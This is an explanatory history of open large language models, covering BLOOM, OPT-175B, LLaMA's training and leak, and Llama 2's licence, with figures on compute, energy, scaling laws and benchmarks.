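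### BigScience and the ROOTS corpus

BigScience began with a grant of computing time on Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris, from GENCI, the French public body that provides supercomputers for research. Hugging Face and French NLP researchers started the project and soon opened it to others. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 1,200 registered participants from 38 countries, in 30 working groups. Hundreds of them contributed directly to something the project released. A much smaller group did the training, including more than half a dozen full-time employees of Hugging Face. Having full-time staff was a considerable advantage over EleutherAI, whose volunteers had day jobs.

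BigScience wanted a multilingual model about as capable as GPT-3, rather than an exact copy, because most large models learned mainly from English. BLOOM is wider than GPT-3 but has fewer layers. Applied to BLOOM, the counting rule used for GPT-3 gives 12 × 70 × 14,336², or 172.6 billion parameters, and the table that turns tokens into numbers adds 3.6 billion. The table is large because BLOOM has about 250,000 possible tokens, five times as many as GPT-3. A larger vocabulary helps with other languages because one built for English breaks their words into many small pieces, which makes text slower to process and means less of it fits in each passage.

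The training data, called ROOTS, holds 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. English makes up 30% of it, simplified Chinese 16%, French 13%, and Spanish and computer code about 11% each. The other languages share the remaining fifth very unequally. Arabic has 75 gigabytes, while Chitumbuka, a language of southern Africa, has 170 kilobytes. The count of 46 languages is therefore a better guide to the corpus's coverage than to the model's abilities.

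BigScience put more human judgement into its data than OpenAI or Meta had. Participants chose many of the sources, and any three fluent speakers of a language could have it added if they took responsibility for selecting and processing its texts. Fluent speakers also set the filters for removing spam and other junk. BigScience asked some owners, such as the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission to use their text. These methods did not produce enough text for a model of this size, so 38% of ROOTS came from OSCAR, a collection drawn from Common Crawl. Because of licences, privacy and its agreements with the owners, BigScience could release only 223 of the 498 datasets in ROOTS publicly. Asking for consent made ROOTS harder for others to reuse than the Pile, which EleutherAI had released in full, including texts whose authors had never agreed.

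BigScience planned to train BLOOM on a single pass through ROOTS, which contains about 341 billion tokens. During the run, DeepMind published its compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. BigScience responded by adding 25 billion repeated tokens, but it didn't have time to do much more. BLOOM was trained on about 2 tokens per parameter and OPT-175B on 1.7. Both projects had followed GPT-3's proportions just before researchers learned that those proportions wasted compute.

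### The failed trial in float16

Before BLOOM, BigScience spent several months trying to train a 104-billion-parameter model on V100 GPUs. The loss kept diverging, and Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* calls the trial "a complete failure". The engineers blame float16, the format Meta also used.

A 16-bit number has only 16 binary digits to divide between range and precision. Float16 uses 5 of them for the exponent, which sets the number's range, and 10 for its significant figures. The largest value it can hold is 65,504, so 256 × 256, which is 65,536, is too large. When a number overflows, the chip records it as infinity, which soon spoils everything calculated from it. Larger models tend to produce larger internal values, which may be why the problem grows with size.

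Bfloat16 also has 16 bits but uses 8 for the exponent, as many as ordinary 32-bit numbers have. It can hold values up to about 3 × 10³⁸, so overflow almost never happens. But it is very imprecise, and cannot represent odd numbers above 256. Training tolerates this well because each step is only a rough correction, and later steps make up for its errors. Small errors do matter when the program adds up many adjustments, so BigScience used 32-bit numbers for those sums and for a master copy of the weights. The V100 does not support bfloat16, so BigScience could switch only when it got access to Jean Zay's new A100s, shortly before the final run.

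Le Scao and colleagues rightly present this explanation as a hypothesis, since the format was not the only thing that changed. During the trial, the team had found that an extra normalisation step just after the token table made training much more stable. They kept the step in BLOOM, although small experiments suggested that it made the model worse at tasks given without examples. They now suspect that bfloat16 may have made the step unnecessary.

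The other evidence fits their account well. Meta's float16 run had similar trouble, and the Microsoft and Nvidia engineers who trained a 530-billion-parameter model also advised against the format. However, BigScience trained its smaller models, up to 7 billion parameters, in float16, and OPT-175B shows that the format can also work for a full-size model with enough supervision. Float16 seems to have made these runs fragile, and bfloat16 removed a major cause of the problem.

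BLOOM's final run began in March 2022 and was fairly uneventful. The loss jumped once and quickly recovered. One or two GPUs failed each week, but four spare machines were available. The program saved a checkpoint every three hours, so a crash lost about an hour and a half of work on average. A software bug and full disks caused several stoppages of 5 to 10 hours. The slides on sam.onl (2026) nevertheless list "frequent loss spikes" for BLOOM, perhaps through confusion with the earlier trial.

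OPT-175B's cluster also seems to have been unusually unreliable. The run had about a hundred restarts, or one every 500 to 600 GPU-days, while BLOOM had one GPU failure every 1,300 to 2,700 GPU-days. Llama 3 405B, a much later Meta model, had 419 failures in 54 days on 16,000 GPUs, or about one every 2,100 GPU-days, according to the sam.onl slides. The three projects probably counted failures differently, but a gap this wide suggests that Meta's difficulties in 2021 came more from bad machines than from the size of the model.

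Averaged over the whole run, including stoppages, each of BLOOM's GPUs did about 99 trillion useful operations per second (TFLOP/s). OPT-175B's GPUs, which were the same type, each did between 58 and 66 TFLOP/s. These averages exclude repeated operations, so they are a fairer comparison than the peak speeds the teams advertised, which were 156 TFLOP/s for BLOOM and 147 TFLOP/s for OPT-175B.

### Splitting a model over hundreds of GPUs

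A complete checkpoint of BLOOM takes up 2.3 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 29 A100s with no room left for computation. Training therefore required splitting the model as well as the text across GPUs. Like NeoX, BLOOM combined data parallelism (several copies of the model processing different text) with tensor and pipeline parallelism, which split each copy.

Tensor parallelism works because GPUs can do most of a layer's arithmetic independently. The feed-forward part of a layer multiplies its input by one table of weights, applies a simple function to each result and then multiplies by a second table. Each GPU holds some columns of the first table, so it can compute its share of the results and apply the function without data from the others. It also holds the matching rows of the second table, which it uses to compute a partial answer. The partial answers from all the GPUs add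 up to the full one. Attention is easier to divide because it already consists of separate units, called heads. The GPUs must exchange results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, so engineers normally use this method only within one machine.

In pipeline parallelism, the program cuts each batch of text into pieces and sends them through the blocks of layers one after another. If the whole batch moved through together, only one block would be working at any time. With p blocks and m pieces, the last piece comes out after m + p − 1 turns, and each block works for m of them. Four blocks are therefore busy 25% of the time with a single piece, but 32/35 or 91% of the time with 32 pieces. The blocks should also be about equal in size. BLOOM's token table needed more memory than a whole layer, so the engineers counted it as an extra layer at each end of the model.

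Meta combined Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism with its own method, Fully Sharded Data Parallel, and did not use pipeline parallelism. In Fully Sharded Data Parallel, each GPU permanently stores only a slice of the weights and of the other values needed for training. Just before a layer runs, the GPUs send one another the missing slices, which they discard afterwards. This increases traffic between machines but avoids having to balance a pipeline. BigScience used a more limited version of the same idea, called ZeRO, which divided up only the running averages that the optimiser keeps for each weight. Hugging Face has since written that the full version has improved so much that it might choose it today.

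### What the shared code saved

BigScience got most of its training software ready-made. Megatron-LM supplied the model code, tensor parallelism, the data loader, and routines that combine several calculations so that the GPU spends less time moving data. DeepSpeed, a free library from Microsoft, supplied pipeline parallelism, ZeRO and a bfloat16 optimiser that one of its developers wrote for the project. Microsoft and Nvidia had already merged the two libraries and used them to train their 530-billion-parameter model, so BigScience knew that the combination worked for models larger than BLOOM.

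Nobody has measured how much time this saved. Cottier estimates that EleutherAI lost two months because no training code had been published, which gives a rough idea, and a group starting with no code would have lost more. Even with good code, the two months before training started were the hardest part of the project for BigScience. The program froze on 48 machines for reasons that had not appeared in smaller tests, and the new optimiser still had bugs.

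Meta needed less help because it had experienced engineers and its own software. It still took tensor parallelism and the starting settings from Megatron-LM, and the newer version of that library made the run faster and more stable. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* reports that the resulting code was about 17% faster than published figures. Meta also released this code, as metaseq.

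The shared software outlasted both projects. LUMI's *Scaling the pre-training of large language models of 100B parameters* describes how to run Megatron-DeepSpeed on thousands of AMD chips at a public supercomputer in Finland. Microsoft's role is a little odd, since it had paid to license GPT-3. Microsoft's developers spent weeks helping BigScience, and the logbook suggests that Meta rented its machines from Azure, the Microsoft cloud service where OpenAI had trained GPT-3.

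### Energy

Le Scao and colleagues list training energy as 324 megawatt-hours for OPT-175B, 433 for BLOOM and 1,287 for GPT-3. These figures cover different things, and comparing the first two is misleading.

The energy figure for BLOOM is 1,082,990 GPU-hours multiplied by 400 watts, the A100's rated power. Those GPU-hours cover almost all of the 118 days, including the stoppages. Le Scao and colleagues had to infer the figure for OPT-175B, and their 324 MWh is what 992 GPUs would use at 400 watts in 34 days, the ideal running time. It also matches Meta's estimate of 75 tonnes of emissions, which leaves out downtime, according to a footnote in *OPT*. At full power for the whole 56 to 63 days, the GPUs would have used 533 to 600 MWh. Idle GPUs use less than that, so the actual figure lies between 324 and 600 MWh, and OPT-175B may well have used more energy than BLOOM. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's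 paper on its next family of models, applies one formula to both "for fair comparison", but its figure for OPT-175B also works out at about 34 days, so it also leaves out downtime.

GPT-3's 1,287 MWh includes the rest of each computer and 10% for cooling and other overheads, so a comparison with BLOOM must also include Jean Zay's other equipment. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, measured a total of 200 kilowatts during training, of which 91 went to cooling, networks and idle computers. Over the whole run, that comes to about 564 MWh. The paper instead adds 257 MWh of idle and infrastructure use to the original 433, for a total of 690. This probably counts some energy twice, because a GPU's rated power already includes what it draws when idle. Either way, BLOOM used roughly half as much energy as GPT-3 for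 about 23% more useful arithmetic. Newer chips explain most of the saving. Patterson and colleagues give 24.6 TFLOP/s for each of OpenAI's V100s, a quarter of what BLOOM's A100s averaged.

Emissions also depend on the source of the electricity. Meta advertised a carbon footprint one seventh of GPT-3's. This is roughly what results from using about a quarter of the energy on a grid with about half the emissions per unit, but the energy estimate assumes that nothing broke during training. BLOOM ran on French electricity, most of it nuclear, which emitted 57 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, against 231 for OPT-175B and 429 for GPT-3. Its GPUs therefore account for only about 25 tonnes. Luccioni and colleagues put the total at 50.5 tonnes, including idle equipment and hardware manufacture. The BLOOM paper gives 81 tonnes because it assumed far more idle consumption.

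All of these figures cover only the final run. Meta estimated that smaller models, experiments and downtime roughly doubled OPT-175B's footprint. BLOOM's final run produced only 37% of the project's emissions, so the total was 2.7 times as large. EleutherAI's tests had added only 50% to NeoX's footprint, although its count may have been less complete. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) cites later research in which development runs make up at least half of the total. Estimates of the resources needed for a replication should therefore be at least double those for the final run.

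### Who could have the weights

Meta let anyone download the smaller OPT models, up to 66 billion parameters, but gave the full model only to approved researchers in universities, government, civil society and company laboratories. The licence prohibited commercial use. Meta wanted researchers to study the model's faults before businesses built products on it. The paper calls the technology "premature for commercial deployment" and warns that OPT-175B readily produces toxic text. Meta also argued that sharing one trained model would save others the energy of training their own.

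Meta's restrictions still allowed a wide range of research. Meta AI's *OPT-175B large language model applications* lists proposals on protein design, proofs in mathematical logic, content moderation, translation for less common languages and bias in survey interviews. Applicants also needed suitable hardware, though Meta had reduced the requirement to 16 V100s, which many universities could provide.

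BigScience let anyone download BLOOM without applying. The model's licence allows commercial use but forbids 13 uses, chosen with the help of the project's ethical charter. These restrictions also cover fine-tuned versions and smaller models trained on BLOOM's output. The code has a separate licence, Apache 2.0, without such restrictions. Because of the forbidden uses, BLOOM has open weights but doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

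BLOOM was much more useful than OPT-175B to a business that wanted to stay within the law. BLOOM's ban on certain uses was no real obstacle to someone planning fraud or propaganda. Meta could refuse an applicant for OPT-175B, but once it had approved one, it had hardly more control than BigScience, because nothing in the model file prevented the recipient from passing it on.

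## LLaMA's training, leak and later commercial licence

Meta's next family of language models, LLaMA, used fewer parameters and more training text than GPT-3, whose proportions OPT-175B and BLOOM had followed. The second smallest of the four LLaMA models had 13 billion parameters and took a quarter of GPT-3's compute to train, yet it beat GPT-3 on most of the benchmarks Meta reported. Meta announced the family in February 2023 and offered the weights only to approved researchers, but they leaked about a week later and anyone could download them.

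### Too many parameters for the data

The idea behind LLaMA's design came from DeepMind. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (March 2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. With the same compute, a model twice as large can be trained on only half as much text.

Most developers had followed OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper, which recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. They therefore put nearly all the extra compute into model size. Hoffmann and colleagues list five of the largest models of the time, with 137 to 530 billion parameters, and none was trained on more than 300 billion tokens.

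To check OpenAI's answer, the DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed the compute at nine levels and trained models of many sizes at each. The loss formed a valley, because the smallest models had too few parameters to predict well and the largest had read too little.
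- They fitted a formula to all the results.

All three methods showed that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should roughly triple. The recommended ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. By this standard, a model with 175 billion parameters should be trained on about 4 trillion tokens, about 13 times as many as GPT-3.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute OpenAI's different answer partly to the learning rate, which a training program lowers gradually over a run. OpenAI's researchers used the same schedule for every model and measured some results partway through. A model in the middle of a long schedule predicts worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so training on less text looked less effective than it was. Most of OpenAI's test runs also used much smaller models, many with under 100 million parameters.

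DeepMind then tested its rule at full scale with a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The new ratio of parameters to tokens probably doesn't account for the whole gain, because DeepMind had also switched to a better optimiser and kept a more precise copy of the weights, and both changes helped in small trials. But a gain this large from a model a quarter the size is hard to explain without the new ratio.

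### How cheaply could someone have matched GPT-3?

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted makes it possible to estimate how much compute GPT-3 wasted. It predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, N, and its training tokens, D:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is a penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is a penalty for reading too little. With GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives

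1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00.

About four fifths of GPT-3's avoidable loss thus came from a shortage of text. A smaller model could accept a larger penalty for size and make up for it by reading more. The cheapest combination with the same predicted loss is about 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens:

1.69 + 0.14 + 0.17 = 2.00.

Training it would take 6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion, or about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what OpenAI used.

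This result, however, calls for 78 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20 and its other two methods support that ratio. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, found the reason for this discrepancy in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have DeepMind's data, so they converted the position and colour of each dot in one of its published charts back into numbers and refitted the formula to 240 of the training runs.

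The published formula fitted those runs badly for two reasons. DeepMind had rounded the last exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the penalty for too little text by about 13%. Its fitting program had also stopped before reaching the best values, because it averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up. One clue was the narrow range DeepMind reported for a key quantity, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. DeepMind's researchers confirmed the mistake.

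The corrected formula is

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658.

It gives GPT-3 a loss of 2.01. Reaching the same loss with the least compute now takes 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, with about 41 billion parameters and 0.78 trillion training tokens. This ratio of 19 tokens per parameter agrees with Chinchilla.

DeepMind's main conclusion therefore still holds, but the compute saving is smaller. GPT-3 used about 1.6 times as much compute as it needed, compared with three times under the original formula. The new figure is also rough, because it extrapolates to 175 billion parameters from a curve fitted to models of at most 16 billion. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another formula, which has about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error when extrapolating to larger models on one large set of training runs.

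### Training LLaMA

Meta's researchers started from the Chinchilla results and trained four models. The compute figures in the table come from the usual formula, and the rest of the table comes from *LLaMA*.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | A100 GPU-hours | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 82,432 | 4.0 × 10²² |
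| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 135,168 | 7.8 × 10²² |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 43 | 530,432 | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 1,022,362 | 5.5 × 10²³ |

Training the largest model used 2,048 A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Each GPU processed about 380 tokens per second, which works out at 21 days for the whole run. LLaMA-13B needed the equivalent of 66 hours on the same cluster.

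At 380 tokens per second, each GPU did about 149 trillion useful operations per second, compared with averages of 99 trillion for BLOOM and 58 to 66 trillion for OPT-175B. Part of the improvement came from Meta's engineers, who used a more efficient way to compute attention, stored the intermediate results that took a lot of computation to recalculate, and let the GPUs exchange data while they were still computing. But the comparison overstates LLaMA's advantage. The GPU-hours for the 65B model are almost exactly what 1.4 trillion tokens would take at that speed, so they probably leave out stoppages, which the averages for the older models include.

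Meta estimates that the whole project used 2,048 GPUs for about five months and consumed 2,638 megawatt-hours, 3.4 times as much energy as the four final training runs combined.

Like the builders of the Pile, Meta assembled its training data from sources that anyone could obtain. Filtered Common Crawl pages made up 67% of the training text, and C4, another cleaned-up version of Common Crawl, made up 15%. The rest was Wikipedia in 20 languages, code from GitHub, books, scientific preprints and answers from the Stack Exchange websites. Meta described the data as publicly available and "compatible with open sourcing", in contrast to the undisclosed book collections used for GPT-3 and Chinchilla. It counted text as public if it could download it, whether or not the owners had agreed. One of its two sources of books was the Pile's Books3, whose authors had never consented.

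Meta borrowed much of the architecture too. Like GPT-3, the model normalises the input of each layer. It uses a feed-forward function from Google's PaLM and marks token positions with the method EleutherAI had used. By late 2022 a team could assemble a better design than GPT-3's from published papers alone.

LLaMA-13B was trained with 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, which is a quarter of GPT-3's compute and less than a model needs to equal GPT-3 by either formula. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.05 for LLaMA-13B, slightly worse than GPT-3's 2.01, so on that basis it should have performed a little worse than GPT-3.

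A better balance between model size and training text therefore explains only part of LLaMA-13B's success. Cleaner data and a newer architecture are the most likely reasons for the rest. LLaMA's training text may also have happened to suit the benchmarks, and DeepMind fitted its formula to its own text, so the predicted losses are only a rough guide to models trained on other text. LLaMA-13B falls below Rethink Priorities' threshold for a "GPT-3-like" model, so after its release, a list of models above that threshold no longer included every model as good as GPT-3.

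### Why Meta trained small models for so long

Meta trained its 7B model on a trillion tokens, five times the roughly 200 billion that DeepMind's scaling rule recommends for a model with 10 billion parameters. The 7B model was still improving at that point, but the same compute would have produced a better model if Meta had used it to train a larger one on fewer tokens.

Meta trained LLaMA on more than 20 tokens per parameter because that ratio accounts only for training compute. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, it is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Running the model also takes about 2 operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes, so a smaller model needs less compute each time someone uses it.

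By the corrected formula, reaching LLaMA-13B's predicted loss with the least training compute would have taken 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, using a model with about 24 billion parameters trained on 460 billion tokens. Meta used 1.2 × 10²² FLOP more, or 18% extra, to train a smaller model that processes each token with about 26 billion operations instead of 48 billion. These savings offset the extra training compute after roughly 550 billion tokens of use, which a popular service could reach but a single laboratory almost certainly would not.

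Laboratories gained more from the memory savings. At two bytes per parameter, LLaMA-13B fills 26 gigabytes, and Meta could run it on a single V100, a GPU already more than five years old. The 24-billion-parameter alternative would have filled 48 gigabytes and needed a second card. OPT-175B had needed 16 V100s. Meta wanted people without much equipment to be able to study its models, but the low memory requirement also meant that a leaked copy would be useful to almost anyone.

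### From gated release to torrent

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and restricted access more tightly than it had for OPT, requiring an application even for the smallest model. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) describes a noncommercial research licence, with access granted "on a case-by-case basis" to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. Meta said these limits were meant "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

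The limits held for a week, until Friday 3 March, when a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the model, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A torrent is a small file that lets people download something from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that the link led to the entire package. At two bytes per parameter, the four models come to about 235 gigabytes. The files presumably came from somebody with approved access, since Meta had given the weights to nobody else.

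The link spread quickly. Someone proposed adding it to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, as CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* describes. On 6 March, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter of a "race to the bottom" from maximal control to maximal diffusion. He thought Meta was using openness to set itself apart from its rivals, and that such incentives were powerful.

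Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but said the company still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Meta continued to share the model with researchers and began asking websites to remove copies, saying that distributing them infringed its copyright. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, published one of these requests and warned users against uploading the weights.

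The largest known takedown followed a notice dated 20 March, in which a firm acting for Meta asked GitHub to remove a repository and other users' copies of it. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories because the firm had alleged that all or most of the copies infringed to the same extent (GitHub, 2023).

On 31 March, GitHub received a counter-notice disputing Meta's claim that material removed from a repository called llama-dl infringed copyright. Whether copyright covers a model's weights is unsettled, because it protects human authorship and a training program, not a person, sets the weights' values. If the weights have no copyright, Meta could enforce its licence against people who had agreed to it but would have much less power over a stranger who found the file online.

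### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, three months after the leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led a subcommittee on technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). They accepted that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field, but complained that Meta had released LLaMA with "seemingly minimal protections" and must have expected it to spread.

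They asked, among other things:

- how many researchers Meta had approved, and how it had chosen them
- what risk assessment it had made before the release
- what it had done since to track the model and limit the damage
- whether it had considered an API instead
- whether it had trained LLaMA on data from Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp users.

The senators' strongest point was that the leak was foreseeable, since Meta was no better able to stop approved researchers from sharing the weights than it had been with OPT-175B. The LLaMA paper reports tests for bias, toxic language and false statements, but the senators found no discussion in it of what would happen if the weights leaked.

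The senators' comparison of LLaMA with ChatGPT was less fair. They noted that ChatGPT refused to write a message from someone pretending to be a relative in need of money, while LLaMA wrote it. But LLaMA was a base model and had not been trained to refuse anything. The same was true of GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM, which had been free to download for 11 months to two years. LLaMA differed from them in being better for its size. The senators' examples of actual misuse were also mild. People had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate Tinder conversations, and Stanford researchers had taken down a demonstration of Alpaca, a chatbot built on LLaMA, after it gave false answers. However, three months is a short time to look for harm, and much fraud goes unnoticed.

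The senators asked for answers by 15 June, but Meta does not appear to have published any. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat to open-source* reports that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an open-science approach. Later that month, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described plans for a version that businesses could use.

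### What the gating prevented

Meta's approval process failed to keep the weights from people it had not approved. Its takedown requests worked against GitHub, which responds to legal notices, but the torrent had no central operator to receive one, so anyone with a fast connection could still download the model.

The remaining restrictions mostly affected people who followed them. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all". He said the model was still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. This describes the approval process fairly but leaves out the licence.

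The licence restrained companies. A business that built a product on leaked weights would have risked a lawsuit from Meta, and customers might have asked where the model came from. Several groups trained open copies of LLaMA from scratch to avoid the restriction. Hobbyists and academics faced less risk, and within weeks of the leak they had produced llama.cpp, which runs LLaMA on ordinary computers, and the chatbots Alpaca and Vicuna.

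The leak's effect on crime is harder to judge. CyberScoop thought that adapting LLaMA to harmful tasks would take a fair amount of technical skill, but that producing spam or disinformation would be easy. Earlier open models could already produce both, at lower quality, and so could ChatGPT if the user worded the request carefully. With LLaMA, users no longer risked losing an account, because no provider monitored what they generated.

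Gating may still have delayed the spread by a few days, and it gave Meta a record of who had applied. An API, which the senators suggested, would have kept the weights secret for much longer, but it would have ruled out much of the research that Meta wanted to encourage, as OpenAI's API had with GPT-3.

### What changed in Llama 2

In July 2023, less than five months after the leak, Meta released a successor that anyone could use, including businesses. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a model similar in design to the first but trained on more text.

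| | LLaMA | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes released | 7B, 13B, 33B, 65B | 7B, 13B, 70B |
| Training tokens | 1.0 or 1.4 trillion | 2.0 trillion |
| Tokens it can read at once | about 2,000 | about 4,000 |
| GPU-hours for the largest model | 1.0 million | 1.7 million |
| Compute for the largest model (FLOP) | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Released chat versions | none | all three sizes |
| Data sources | listed | not listed |
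| Commercial use | forbidden | allowed, with limits |

Meta trained the small Llama 2 models even further past the compute-optimal point, using nearly 300 tokens per parameter for the 7B model. The loss of all the models was still falling when training stopped.

The main change to the architecture was grouped-query attention, which Meta used in the larger models. As it generates text, a language model stores some numbers for every earlier token, and each attention head normally has its own set. These sets take up a great deal of memory when the text is long and there are many users. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set, which saves memory and makes the model cheaper to run.

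Meta also gave Llama 2 the fine-tuning that the first LLaMA had lacked. It trained Llama 2-Chat on example conversations and then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of which of its answers are better. Llama 2-Chat declines many harmful requests. Touvron and colleagues considered the fine-tuning necessary because open base models could match GPT-3 but could not replace a finished product such as ChatGPT.

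The new release met some of the senators' criticisms. The paper has a long section on safety, and according to it the training data included nothing from Meta's own products or services. Meta held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time for enough red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Meta (2023) later told the British government's AI Safety Summit that it had also checked whether its models could help people make weapons, and had found only marginal effects. In the same submission, Meta mentioned public testing by more than 2,500 hackers at the DEF CON conference in August. The weights were already out by then, so the testing could improve later models but not the copies people already had.

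Meta had no more control over Llama 2 than over the leaked LLaMA. It released the base models alongside the chat versions, so anyone who disliked the chat models' refusals could start from a base model that had not been trained to refuse.

Meta became less open about its training data with Llama 2. The original LLaMA paper named every source and its share of the text, but the Llama 2 paper describes only "a new mix of publicly available online data", so an outsider could no longer attempt to rebuild the training set.

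### The commercial licence and its limits

Llama 2's licence lets most businesses use the model for free. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users just before the release must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. This affected only a handful of Meta's largest competitors. A start-up that grew past the limit later would not lose its rights, because the limit applies only to user numbers at the release date.

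The licence also prohibits anyone from using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model, and it requires all users to follow a policy that forbids uses such as fraud, violence and weapons development. The ban on using the output was probably the greater obstacle for companies training their own models, since developers were by then using text from one model to train another.

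Meta called Llama 2 open source. The Open Source Initiative objected within days because the licence excluded particular users and purposes, which open-source licences may not do. Meta had not released the training data either. The difference between open weights and open source hardly mattered to most start-ups, as they could download the model, alter it and sell products built on it. It mattered more to researchers who wanted to know what data the model was trained on, and to developers who wanted to be sure that Meta could not set conditions on their work.

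Meta said that by July 2023 it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA, or about 700 a day since the announcement. The figure counts requests rather than approvals, but that many applicants would have been hard to examine closely. In September, Meta reported more than 30 million downloads of Llama-based models through Hugging Face, over 10 million of them in the previous 30 days. That total includes versions fine-tuned by others, and one person or automated system can download a model many times, so there were far fewer users than downloads.

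## How well the open models matched GPT-3 on benchmarks

OPT-175B came closest to GPT-3 of the three large models that EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience released in 2022. It roughly equalled GPT-3 on many tests of common sense and reading. BLOOM did somewhat worse in English, and GPT-NeoX-20B, with a ninth of GPT-3's parameters, did worse still. All three were well behind GPT-3 on a broad test of factual knowledge. The size of the gap depends on the test and, to a surprising degree, on how the tester words and scores the questions.

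### What the developers reported

Meta tested OPT-175B on 16 standard tasks, such as choosing the sensible ending to a story or answering school science questions, and followed OpenAI's prompts as closely as it could. *OPT* reports that, without examples in the prompt, the model roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. On the other three, both model families' scores varied erratically with model size, probably because the tests were short. One has only 56 questions, so a single answer changes the score by 1.8 points.

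Differences in testing may explain some of the poor results. On MultiRC, a reading test, Meta's team also ran davinci, the largest GPT-3 model sold through OpenAI's API, and could not reproduce OpenAI's published score. On WiC, a test of word meanings, OPT always beat GPT-3. Meta left both tests out of its averages because each seemed to systematically favour either GPT-3 or OPT.

Meta's paper is less clear about how OPT performed when prompts included examples. OPT lagged behind GPT-3 according to the chart's caption, but the two performed similarly on average according to the text. Nothing in the results suggests that OPT was better than GPT-3 at learning from examples, the ability that had made people want GPT-3's weights.

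OPT-175B also differed from davinci in ways the averages don't show. It was better at recognising racist and sexist statements, but it produced more toxic text. Meta suspected that the Reddit conversations in the training data had caused both.

Black and colleagues compared GPT-NeoX-20B with four GPT-3 models on OpenAI's API, whose sizes they estimated because OpenAI had not confirmed them. EleutherAI could afford to test GPT-3 only without examples in the prompt. On arithmetic, EleutherAI's models did consistently better for their size than GPT-3. Some of this advantage may have come from memorization, because the Pile, on which EleutherAI's models were trained, contains a lot of mathematics, and earlier research had found that GPT-J was more likely to get a sum right if that sum appeared often in the Pile.

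Putting five examples in the prompt raised GPT-NeoX-20B's average score by 6.0 points, compared with 1.8 points for a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta's FairSeq family. A small copy of GPT-3 could evidently learn from examples, although EleutherAI had no comparable GPT-3 runs to measure it against.

EleutherAI first announced that NeoX did worse than the FairSeq model on standard tests, then found that a bug in the code that joined the parts of the model had lowered NeoX's scores. The paper gave the corrected results, but long afterwards people still asked why the model had been disappointing.

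BigScience did not run GPT-3 in its tests of BLOOM, so its results are most useful for comparing BLOOM with OPT-175B. On a selection of English comprehension tasks, BLOOM generally did worse than OPT when the prompt contained no examples, but matched or beat it when the prompt contained one. Both models did little better than guessing on most of those tasks, which makes BLOOM's one-example results less impressive.

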